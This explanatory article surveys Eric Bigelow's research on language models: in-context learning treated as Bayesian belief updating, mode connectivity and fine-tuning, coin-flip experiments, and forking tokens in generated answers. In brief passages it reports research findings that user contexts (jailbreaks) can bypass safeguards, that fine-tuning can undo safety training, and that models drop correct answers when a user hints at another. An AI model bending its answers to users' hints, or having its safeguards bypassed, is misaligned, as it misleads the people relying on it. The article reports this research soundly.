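# Eric Bigelow's research on in-context learning, model beliefs and mechanistic mode connectivity

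## Who is Eric Bigelow, and what does it mean to study a language model's beliefs?

Eric Bigelow is a cognitive scientist who studies large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with methods that psychologists developed for studying people. Bigelow and various co-authors treat a language model as a learner. As the model processes a text, it gives some interpretations more probability than others, and the researchers call these probabilities the model's beliefs. They measure how these beliefs shift and try to predict the changes. The work is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain why neural networks behave as they do. It also matters for safety, because users can change a model's behaviour by what they type, sometimes in ways its developers tried to prevent.

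Bigelow's early work was about human minds. In 2016 Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published *Inferring Priors in Compositional Cognitive Models*, a conference paper on how to work out which concepts a learner favours before seeing any data. Bigelow then did doctoral research in Harvard's psychology department, publishing with the psychologist Tomer Ullman, and also worked with Hidenori Tanaka's group at NTT Research in California. Bigelow worked with Tanaka on *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), which examines whether fine-tuning changes how a neural network reaches its answers. Ullman and Tanaka are joint senior authors of Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues' *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), which set the direction for most of Bigelow's later work.

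Eric Bigelow recently completed a PhD at Harvard. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) cites the thesis, "Towards a Cognitive Science of Large Language Models", as a 2026 dissertation, so the many descriptions of Bigelow as a Harvard student are out of date. Bigelow now appears to work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The March 2026 version of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* lists Goodfire as Bigelow's first affiliation, ahead of Harvard and NTT Research, and Goodfire includes the paper in its own list of research. Bigelow also helped to organise CogInterp (2025), a workshop on cognition in neural networks, with Jennifer Hu, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Noah Goodman and four others. The workshop was held at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

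### Language models and in-context learning

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. After the words "The capital of France is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, giving most of it to "Paris". To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model's context is everything it takes as input at a given step, including the tokens it has just produced.

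A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input. Bigelow and co-authors used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, in both of the 2026 papers above. Each of its layers holds 4,096 activations for every token it processes. Researchers with a copy of the model can read and change these activations, but those who can reach a model only through a company's website see just the text and sometimes the token probabilities.

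Suppose a user types "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:". A capable model will most likely continue with "pain", the French for bread, although the user never mentioned French or translation. The context has changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and contrast it with in-weights learning, which happens during training. Their examples are often lists like this one, but instructions, conversations and stories can have a similar effect.

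"Learning" may not be the right word, since the model had already been trained on plenty of French and the two word pairs only indicated which of its many abilities the user wanted. Bigelow and co-authors build on this reading. They assume that training leaves a model with many latent concepts, which are patterns or rules that nobody observes directly, and that the context makes some of them more probable than others.

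### Prior, evidence, posterior and log odds

The arithmetic for this kind of reweighting comes from Bayesian statistics. For example, a man might wonder whether his neighbour is away. She travels about one week in five, so he starts with a probability of 20%, called the prior. Then he sees that her windows are dark. They are always dark when she travels, and dark on one evening in eight when she is at home, so a dark evening is eight times as likely if she is away. This factor of eight measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by eight gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%, called the posterior. A second dark evening raises the odds to 16 to 1 (94%), and a third to 128 to 1 (over 99%).

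Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the man starts at log odds of −2 and each dark evening adds 3, which takes him to 1, then 4, then 7. Log odds of zero mean a probability of one half. The log odds climb in equal steps, but the probability changes quickly near one half and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The addition works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If her only lamp has broken, he learns little more from three dark evenings than from one.

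Bigelow and co-authors write the same calculation for a language model. With c for a concept, c′ for its alternative and x for the context:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

On the left are the posterior log odds. The first term on the right holds the prior, which the model brings from training, and the second holds the evidence in the context. A further equation, which Bigelow and colleagues took over in 2023 from earlier work by Sang Michael Xie and others, connects these beliefs to the text that comes out:

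p(y|x) = Σ p(y|h) · p(h|x)

Here y is the next token and h ranges over the candidate hypotheses. The formula multiplies the token's probability under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's posterior, then adds up the results. In the word list example, suppose, with invented numbers, that "French translations" has a posterior of 0.9 and "words from assorted languages" has 0.1, and that "pain" has a probability of 0.95 under the French hypothesis and 0.25 under the other. The model should then give "pain" a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.88.

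These papers use "belief" to mean a probability of this sort, without implying conscious thought. Bigelow and colleagues use Bayesian inference both as a theory of in-context learning and as a tool for modelling data. The tool is useful if its equations predict what the model does next, even if the theory turns out wrong. A good fit doesn't prove that the network computes anything resembling Bayes' rule.

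### Cognitive interpretability

The 2023 paper calls its approach "cognitive interpretability" and places it between two established ways of studying language models, benchmarks and mechanistic interpretability. A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers. Its score shows how often a model succeeds but very little about how. Mechanistic interpretability traces circuits, which are groups of neurons and connections that together carry out an operation such as copying a sequence or adding numbers. Circuit tracing can be exact, but it requires access to the model's internals and has explained only simple operations. Bigelow and colleagues wanted to identify the concepts behind more complex behaviour without examining the model's internals. They liken their work to cognitive science and circuit tracing to neuroscience.

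To study a model's beliefs, a researcher systematically changes the input and observes how the output changes. Bigelow and co-authors chose coin flips because a request for random flips has no single correct answer. They gave a model a series such as Heads, Heads, Tails, repeated a few or many times, and recorded the probability of each possible continuation. Then they wrote down simple procedures that might have produced the output, including a weighted coin, a fixed repeating pattern and a generator whose next flip depends only on the last few, and checked which matched. Some models switched quite sharply from random-looking flips to strict repetition.

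The method can only identify hypotheses that the researcher thought to include. In theory the hypotheses cover every possible computer program, but the 2023 paper tests only a handful, and one of them will fit best even if they all fit poorly. The same problem remains in *Stories in Space*, where Bigelow and colleagues chose their sets of concepts by hand. They acknowledge this as a limitation that their work shares with Bayesian models of human thought.

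Much else in the approach also comes from those models of human thought. Psychologists such as Joshua Tenenbaum, Noah Goodman and Piantadosi describe learning a concept as a search through possible rules, which are like small programs, with a prior that favours shorter ones. In this Bayesian account, children's understanding of counting, for instance, can shift suddenly because one hypothesis has overtaken another. As with the dark windows, steady evidence can produce an abrupt change of mind. Bigelow and co-authors applied this idea to language models and, like the psychologists, followed the learner through the whole course of learning instead of testing only at the end.

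The term "cognitive interpretability" has been used more loosely since 2023. The organisers of CogInterp still place it between behavioural tests and mechanistic work, and ask how a model does something as well as whether it can. But they describe the subject as the processes inside a model, without the earlier rule against looking at activations. Bigelow's later papers, on steering and on stories, read and alter activations.

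Ku, Griffiths and colleagues at Princeton have a related programme. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), they argue that understanding these models poses much the same problem as understanding the human mind once did, and that the methods of cognitive science can help again. The title refers to three levels distinguished by the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Cognitive interpretability mostly studies the procedure, whereas the Princeton group's best-known example starts from the problem.

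According to Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* (2024), GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, could decode text in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet but failed when the shift was 12. Thomas Griffiths attributed the failure to the model's training data, because people on the internet often use the 13-place shift to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions but rarely use the 12-place one. The task has one right answer, so a perfectly rational solver would not need a prior, but GPT-4's prior from training still affected its performance. Bigelow's experiments, by contrast, mostly test what happens to a prior when the context supplies more and more evidence against it.

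Griffiths also had a result that is a reason for care with Bayesian explanations, because a Bayesian model can fit behaviour well and still give the wrong reason for it. When people estimate the chances of combined events, their answers break the rules of probability in a regular way. Psychologists had explained this by supposing that people unknowingly make Bayesian estimates from past experience, but language models make the same errors and, on Griffiths's account, lack that experience. Harvard Magazine quotes Griffiths as hoping for "a better explanation" of the human data.

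### In-context learning as a safety problem

Bigelow is also one of 42 authors of a research agenda on AI safety, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). It sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions. Seven of the problems concern the scientific understanding of language models, six concern the methods for building and deploying them, and five concern society, from the choice of values to governance. The agenda classes 13 of the 18 as fully technical. It lists some authors as major contributors and others as advisers, but Bigelow as neither, and it does not state who wrote which part, so Bigelow's contribution cannot be identified. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues expected some of the problems to change form or disappear as models improved.

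In-context learning comes first among the 18. It makes models useful, since a few lines of text can set them to a new task, but it also makes it hard to be sure how they will behave. Developers test a model before release, but they cannot test it with every text that users will later supply. Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody can predict when a context will bring out a dangerous ability or bypass a safeguard without knowing how in-context learning works. Users had already found contexts that bypass safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and newer models accepted longer inputs, which gave users more room to try.

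The agenda describes two rival explanations of in-context learning. The first is sophisticated pattern-matching, in which the model recognises which training task the context resembles. Anwar and colleagues put Bigelow's 2023 paper in this group. They object that such accounts cover learning from worked examples but not learning from feedback, learning several tasks in sequence, or learning tasks that are really new. Pattern-matching can explain the French word list more easily than it could explain learning a language absent from the training data. The second explanation, known as mesa-optimization, is that the trained network runs its own learning algorithm. Mathematicians have proved that networks of the relevant type can do this in principle, and small networks trained on problems like fitting a line to points appear to do it. Researchers disagree about which algorithm these small networks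 use, and it was unclear in 2024 whether models trained on ordinary language do anything similar.

The agenda also includes a proof by Aleksandar Petrov, one of its co-authors, and colleagues that a fairly small network can approximate any continuous function if it receives the right prompt. If this held for real models, there would always be a prompt that produces the forbidden behaviour, however much safety training the model had received. The proof relies on hand-set weights and unrealistically long prompts, so it shows what is possible but provides little evidence about the models people use.

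The agenda also reports findings by Jerry Wei and colleagues that are easy to describe in terms of priors and evidence. Larger models have stronger priors about what words mean, yet context can override those priors more easily than in smaller models. Training a model to follow instructions strengthens the priors further and makes them harder to override. Anwar and colleagues suggested that developers who understood how such training choices affect in-context learning might be able to strengthen or weaken it.

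## Does fine-tuning change how a neural network reaches its answers?

Two image classifiers can score equally well for different reasons. One recognizes cows by their shape, while the other relies on the grass that usually appears in photographs of cows, so it fails on a cow standing on a beach. A developer might fine-tune the second network on pictures whose backgrounds don't indicate the animal, hoping that it will learn to rely on shape. Unlike in-context learning, fine-tuning changes the network's weights, but the network may still rely on the grass afterward.

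Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023). Ekdeep Singh Lubana led the theory, and Lubana and Bigelow together led the coding and evaluation of the experiments. The team looked at what lies between two trained networks.

### Loss barriers

A network's loss measures how wrong its answers are. For a classifier, the loss grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights a little at a time. A set of weights with a loss close to zero is called a minimiser, and large networks have infinitely many of them.

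A set of weights is a list of numbers, so anyone with two networks of the same design can mix them. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists, the straight path between them consists of the mixtures (1−t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1. Halfway along, every weight is the average of the two originals. Each mixture is a working network with a loss of its own. Suppose the networks at the ends have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and the halfway network has a loss of 1.2. The average of the two ends is 0.2, so the halfway loss is 1.0 too high. The largest such excess anywhere on the path is the loss barrier:

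barrier = max over t of [ L((1−t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − (1−t)L(θ₁) − tL(θ₂) ]

Minimisers are mode connected if some path between them has no barrier, and linearly mode connected if the straight path has none.

A barrier can also separate two networks that do the same thing. For example, a network of two neurons can return whatever number it receives, with one neuron handling positive numbers and the other negative ones. The input and output weights might be 1 and 1 for the first neuron and −1 and −1 for the second. If the neurons swap places, the network still works, but averaging the two versions' weights gives all zeros, so the averaged network always returns 0. Putting the neurons back in the same order removes the barrier. Lubana and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of one network to match the other's before looking for barriers. Finding the exact best order would take far too long in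 a real network, so they used an approximate method that works one layer at a time.

### What the paper claims

Lubana and colleagues define a mechanism by what a network ignores. They treat an image as the product of separate factors, such as shape and background, then change one factor at a time and check whether the loss rises. If it doesn't, the network is invariant to that factor. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same factors, so the shape classifier and the grass classifier are dissimilar. Because the test uses only the networks' answers, two networks that reach the same answers through different circuits would count as similar, and so would two that differ only on a factor the researchers didn't vary.

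Their central claim is that if two minimisers have no barrier-free straight path between them, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of the neurons, then they rely on different mechanisms. But networks joined by such a path can also rely on different mechanisms. The paper gives the example of a purely linear model, where any mixture of two exact solutions is also an exact solution, whichever features each of them uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn, in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the absence of a barrier guarantees nothing about mechanisms.

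The paper claims in its abstract to demonstrate this, but calls it a conjecture in the main text and supports it mostly with experiments. An appendix contains a proof for a much simpler case, in which networks with one hidden layer and no remaining error are trained on artificial data whose features differ in complexity. Two such networks cannot be linearly connected, in any order of neurons, if they rely on features of different complexity. This is the opposite direction from the conjecture, which is that networks that cannot be connected in this way have different mechanisms. The appendix also contains an argument that networks can be connected if their neurons switch on for the same inputs. Completing the proof would require showing that networks with the same mechanisms always have neurons that match in this way.

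Curved paths are better understood. Earlier theorems imply that a continuous low-loss path joins any two minimisers, even if their mechanisms differ, as long as the network has a few more neurons than it needs and meets some technical conditions.

### Experiments with planted cues

To get networks with known mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues added cues to standard sets of small images. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they added a three-by-three-pixel box whose position indicated the class. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, the box's colour indicated the first digit of the class number and its position indicated the second. They also used Dominoes, which joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of a garment, with one kind of garment for each class. Neural networks tend to learn the easiest useful feature, and a box is much easier to recognise than the object in a photograph.

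The researchers trained two common types of image network, VGG-13 and ResNet-18, with and without the cues. They tested each network on images with the cue intact, removed or randomised, and on images that kept the cue but had a different photograph behind it. Randomising the box cue made no difference to networks trained without it, but badly hurt the performance of those trained with it.

Every straight path between these dissimilar networks had a barrier, even after reordering. The researchers easily found curved paths by training a third set of weights to serve as the bend in a quadratic curve. The loss stayed low along the whole curve, but only on the kind of data used to find it. On images with altered cues, the networks along the path behaved differently from one another, as one would expect if the mechanism changes along the way.

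Next they took networks trained with cues and fine-tuned them on clean images for 100 passes through the data. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), no barrier appeared, and the networks responded to altered images much as before. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped relying on the box. Both changes happened at every learning rate if all the original training images had contained a correct cue. Those networks had learned nothing about the photographs, so fine-tuning had no existing ability to build on.

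The cue can survive because clean images contain no box. Weights that respond only to boxes hardly affect the loss on these images, so training is unlikely to change them much. The network can get better at classifying clean images and still follow a box when one appears. A large learning rate is a poor remedy because it also destroys useful features and makes fine-tuning almost the same as training from scratch. With the 2,500 clean images used in the paper's later tests, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached only 47.5% accuracy.

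### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues used the conjecture to design a remedy. If a barrier implies a different mechanism, then training a network to put a barrier between itself and its old weights should change its mechanism. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), needs the original network, some of its training images with cues, and a small set of clean images. It minimises a sum of three terms:

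L = L_CE + L_B + L_I / K

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on the clean images, and keeps the network accurate.

L_B is the barrier term. At each step the program picks a random point on the straight path between the current weights and the original ones, favouring the middle. It measures the loss there on images with cues, and the penalty is the distance between this loss and 1. Without a target, the loss could grow indefinitely. A loss of 1 means giving the correct label a probability of about 37%, so the term raises a barrier where the loss would otherwise be near zero.

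L_I is the invariance term. For each of the K classes, the program averages the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, once over images with cues and once over clean images. The penalty is the squared distance between the two averages, summed over the classes. It pushes the network to represent a cat the same way with or without a box.

The paper compares CBFT with ordinary fine-tuning and two other recent methods. Kirichenko and colleagues replace the last layer and train only the new one on clean data. Kumar and colleagues do the same and then fine-tune the whole network. The table shows percentage accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where 60% of the original training images contained a cue.

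| Method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random image, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

A network that ignored the box would score the same in the first three columns and about 10%, the rate of random guessing, in the last. CBFT comes close to this and loses less than two points of accuracy on clean images. Networks fine-tuned with the other three methods still mostly rely on the box.

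CBFT did worse on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the training images carried cues, it scored 28.5% without a cue and 72.9% with one. With the photograph randomised, it still scored 46.0%, compared with 1% for guessing. Kumar and colleagues' method scored 19.6% on that test, though it also recognised fewer clean images. The paper describes CBFT's networks as "completely invariant" to the cues, but its CIFAR-100 results don't fit that description.

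Both added terms matter. Removing the barrier term raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the photograph randomised from 14.6% to 81.6% in the 60% condition. Without the invariance term, one network on Dominoes scored 71.3% with no cue but 20.1% with the correct cue. Its mechanism had changed but was hardly better, because it had learned to avoid whichever answer the cue suggested.

The comparison somewhat favours CBFT because it trains on both clean images and images with cues, while the other methods use only clean ones. CBFT also requires a developer to know which cue is misleading and to have images without it. Real backgrounds are much harder to isolate than a planted box, and the paper leaves tests on natural images to future work.

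### From images to text

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues had meanwhile found a similar pattern in text, reported in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language network, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer. They did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but some relied on shared words and would accept that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge". The copies fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between them, and the groups largely matched whether a copy relied on shared words. Reordering neurons didn't lower the barriers between groups, because the best match the researchers found was the neurons' existing order. They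 found similar groups in models that detect paraphrases.

This makes it risky to assume that fine-tuned copies of one model always stay connected. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining networks, reports that they usually do, because fine-tuning tends to move the weights only a short distance.

Barriers between separately trained language models are harder to interpret. In 2023 Lubana and colleagues accounted for the fact that neurons can be reordered without changing what a network computes, and argued that other such symmetries were unlikely to matter. But transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more of these symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that accounting for them can shrink or remove barriers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter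 Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends such alignment to separately trained language models with up to about a billion weights. These results don't contradict the conjecture, which allows for all such symmetries, but they mean that a barrier may only show that nobody has yet found the right alignment.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Bigelow's four co-authors on the 2023 paper later studied, without Bigelow, what happens inside a network when fine-tuning does change its behaviour. The acknowledgements thank Bigelow for early discussions. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers mainly to count the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned them to count b. In the fine-tuning data, b often appeared exactly once more than a, so a network could count a as before and add one, and many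 did. When the learning rate had been small, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the original count. The researchers call the added part a "wrapper" around an ability that is still there.

Jain and colleagues found much the same in small models that write children's stories. After one kind of fine-tuning against plot twists, 12% of a model's stories contained a twist. Thirty steps of training to include twists raised this to 56%, compared with 31% for a model whose original training contained no twists. They concluded that a user could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for an unrelated task.

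Fine-tuning can erase the underlying ability if it goes on long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but could still interpret them in text they were given. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning, as random variation in the updates slowly shifted the weights. Halving the learning rate doubles the time before the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time before the ability does. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap.

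Evidence from larger language models also suggests that fine-tuning largely uses mechanisms the model already has. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models with up to 70 billion weights that drop a correct answer when the user writes something like "I think the answer is B". They traced this to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In three of five models, resetting eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight. The heads were already active before any assistant training, and most of the models already followed such hints in plain text at that stage. Training on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering questions, none with a hint, was enough to bring out the same behaviour in chat format.

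Later training did change how strongly the models followed hints. The effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons of models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. These results are for multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest part when models wrote free answers. The 2023 definition of a mechanism would miss this change because it depends on whether altering the input raises the loss, not on how much. A model that occasionally follows hints and one that often follows them would therefore count as the same.

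## Does a language model's behaviour change gradually or suddenly?

Fine-tuning takes many small updates, but a context can change a model's behaviour within a few tokens. Bigelow and co-authors have studied how abrupt such changes are, first as a model reads a growing pattern and, in later work, as it writes an answer.

### Reading coin flips

In a 2023 study, Bigelow and colleagues gave language models two tasks. In the generation task, they asked for 1,000 flips of a weighted coin with a stated chance of tails. They collected 200 sequences from each model at each of 13 settings, from 5% to 95% tails, and analysed 50 flips from each sequence. In the judgement task, they showed the model a sequence, asked whether it came from a random process or a non-random algorithm, and recorded the probabilities of the answers "Random" and "Non". Their main model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5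 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. They also tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several older models.

GPT-3.5's flips had roughly the requested share of tails, but its sequences stayed closer to the average than a real coin's would, with too few long runs of heads or tails. People make the same mistake when they invent random flips. GPT-4 had a weaker form of this bias, and ChatGPT showed no clear sign of it. The models mostly alternated heads and tails when asked for exactly 50% tails, so the researchers used 51% for their main comparison.

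A simple rule, the window-average model, reproduces part of this behaviour using only the last five flips. If p is the requested chance of tails and m is the share of tails among those five, the next flip is tails with probability 2p − m, kept between 0 and 1. For a fair coin, four heads and one tail give m = 0.2, so the next flip is tails with probability 0.8. After five heads in a row, the next flip is always tails. The rule comes from a theory that people avoid long runs because their short-term memory is limited. But GPT-3.5 repeated some sequences of 20 flips more often than the rule predicts, perhaps because it had memorised parts of them.

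For the judgement task, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 increasingly long sequences that repeated a short pattern, such as heads-tails-tails. The model at first gave "Random" a high probability, then switched quickly to "Non". It did this for nine short patterns, though the switch came at different sequence lengths. Length alone can't explain the switch, because the average probability of "Random" stayed near 60% for truly random sequences of up to the same length.

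A later version, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, switched in a similar way when it had to continue a repeating three-flip pattern. Of the 64 possible six-flip continuations, three match a given pattern, one for each starting point, so random flips would match about 5% of the time. With enough context, the model gave matching continuations a probability close to 100%.

The researchers tested whether the model had lost track of its instructions and was copying the nearest text. They added long strings of alternating heads and tails to questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Even after hundreds of these tokens, GPT-3.5 usually kept at least a 5% chance of answering the question at each step. If that chance holds at every step, almost any sampled text will eventually return to the question.

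Most older models never switched, and GPT-3.5's switches became less clear for patterns of eight to twelve flips. Among the open models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2 fine-tuned on human preferences switched sharply, but smaller models and those without such training had fairly flat curves.

### Selecting one hypothesis or averaging several

Bigelow and colleagues interpreted the sharp switches as evidence of model selection, in which a learner uses only its most probable hypothesis to make predictions. Its predictions therefore change all at once when another hypothesis becomes more probable. The researchers expected a gradual change from averaging, in which a learner combines the predictions of all its hypotheses, as in the earlier formula for the next token.

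But exact averaging can also produce a sharp S-shaped curve. Suppose a learner gives a repeating pattern a prior of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise expects a fair coin. A matching flip is certain under the pattern and has probability one half under the coin, so each match doubles the odds of the pattern. After n matching flips, the odds are 2ⁿ to 999.

| Matching flips | Probability of the pattern | Next flip matches, averaging | Next flip matches, selection |
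|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 51% | 50% |
| 7 | 11% | 56% | 50% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 100% |
| 13 | 89% | 95% | 100% |
| 16 | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The pattern becomes the more probable hypothesis at the tenth flip. Raising its probability from 10% to 90% means multiplying the odds by 81, which takes a little over six doublings. An averaging learner's judgement would therefore seem constant for several flips, change over the next six or so, and then level off. This would look like a jump on a chart covering 100 flips, like Bigelow and colleagues' chart of judgements.

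Their illustration has the same problem. An appendix gives the pattern a prior of 25% and halves the likelihood of the random hypothesis with every flip, so selection switches to the pattern at the second flip and averaging gives it a probability above 90% by the fifth. Yet the chart covers 100 flips and shows averaging as a slow, steady change.

The researchers recognised that the observed curves were smoother than strict selection would predict. They proposed a compromise that raises each posterior to a power τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A τ of 1 gives averaging, and a very large τ gives selection. With two hypotheses, τ multiplies the log odds, so a τ of 3 would shorten the six-flip change in the example to about two flips. If each flip at most doubles the odds, a two-flip change would be evidence against exact averaging, but a six-flip change would not. The paper describes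 the observed switches as rapid but gives no figures for their width.

Measuring the width of the switch would help distinguish selection from averaging, but it wouldn't settle the question, because nobody knows how much weight a model gives each flip. If each flip had so little weight that the switch came at the fiftieth flip instead of the tenth, exact averaging would need about 32 flips to go from 10% to 90%. A much narrower switch at that point could mean selection, or a far smaller prior with more weight on each flip. A single curve's position and width aren't enough to determine the three unknowns: the prior, the weight of a flip and τ.

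Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* that a perfectly pretrained language model would average over hypotheses when it learns from examples in its context. Real models are not perfectly trained, so some might select one hypothesis instead. Bigelow and co-authors later fitted S-shaped curves to the effects of prompting and activation steering.

The 2023 paper argues, independently of this dispute, that the common practice of averaging learning curves over many examples can hide sudden changes. If each example causes a sudden change at a different point, the average rises smoothly. Following individual sequences, as the coin-flip study did, can reveal such changes.

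### Forks in the model's own writing

A model's own output can also change what it writes next. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forking tokens, which are single tokens that would lead to a very different outcome if another likely token took their place. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, has five steps:

1. The model answers a question by choosing the most probable token every time. This answer is the base path.
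2. At each position in the base path, the researchers find up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They insert each one in turn and have the model complete the answer 30 times.
3. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracts the final answer from each completion.
4. A program combines these answers into an outcome distribution for each position, giving the probability of every final answer from that point on.
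5. Two statistical tests look for abrupt changes along the base path and for alternative tokens that would have changed the outcome.

The paper uses a question about who is Britain's head of state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is about to write the current year and has a 0.6 probability of writing "2021" and a 0.4 probability of writing "2024". It names Queen Elizabeth 90% of the time after "2021" and 5% of the time after "2024". Before the model writes the year, the probability that it will name her is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Once it has written "2021", that probability is 0.9.

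The first test, change-point detection, measures how far each outcome distribution is from the one at the start. It fits straight lines to these distances and estimates whether there is a break between the lines. The researchers counted an answer as having a change point if the odds of at least one break were above 9 to 1.

The second test, survival analysis, estimates the chance of getting through the whole answer without sampling a token that sharply changes the outcome. At each position, the hazard h is the total probability of tokens that would do so. The standard formula for survival over T tokens is

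S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

With a hazard of 2% at each of 100 tokens, survival is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The formula for survival in the December 2024 preprint is one minus the product of the hazards, which looks like a misprint. With small hazards, that expression would stay close to 1, but in the paper's description, survival falls as hazards accumulate.

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, with 30 questions for each of seven tasks. One analysis used about a million tokens and cost about $2.

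| Task | What the model had to do | Answers with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track which way up a coin is | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve maths problems with free answers | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
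| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

For one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome for the first part of the response. Then the model wrote "Mia", and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. The model went on to place Sara in a film she wasn't in. Confidence was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so a test of the finished answer would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

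Some forks occurred at less obvious tokens. In a maths problem whose correct answer was 21, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket at one point and $504 if it wrote "by". The probability of a change point had a slight positive correlation with the probability of the token, so forking tokens were not especially improbable.

The table needs careful reading because many of the change points in LastLetter occurred when the model wrote its answer, which settled an outcome that had been uncertain until then. Change points in MMLU and AQuA also often came near the end. This kind of fork is less surprising than one caused by a bracket.

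The two tests can also give different results. CoinFlip has no change points, but its average survival is only 0.20. A token with a 5% probability hardly affects the overall distribution, even if it would reverse the answer, but 30 positions with such a token would reduce survival to 21%. Across the dataset, the number of change points had almost no correlation with survival.

Bigelow and colleagues suggested that forks might also result from model selection, with a new token changing which latent concept is most probable. Averaging could explain them as well. The word "Mia" is very strong evidence about whose name will follow, so even an exact averaging model would change its prediction in one step. They argued that it is more unusual for the model to then continue the text as if its mistake were intended. A person who accidentally said "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story probably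 wouldn't change the plot to fit.

### More samples, smoother curves

An outcome distribution based on 30 completions is only an estimate. If the true probability of an answer is 50%, the estimate is typically off by about nine percentage points, so neighbouring positions can look quite different even if the model's chances of giving each answer haven't changed. The 2024 team had already seen false change points in stable answers and had adjusted the test by hand to reduce them. Their formula also weights each sampled completion by its probability, although more probable completions already appear more often, so a few completions could dominate the estimate.

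Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, used far more samples. They tested two models with eight billion weights each, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason at length, on 100 MMLU questions. They drew 200 completions for each likely token, at every token position for Llama and at every sentence for DeepSeek. The dataset contains 1.77 billion tokens. For two questions they drew 1,000 completions.

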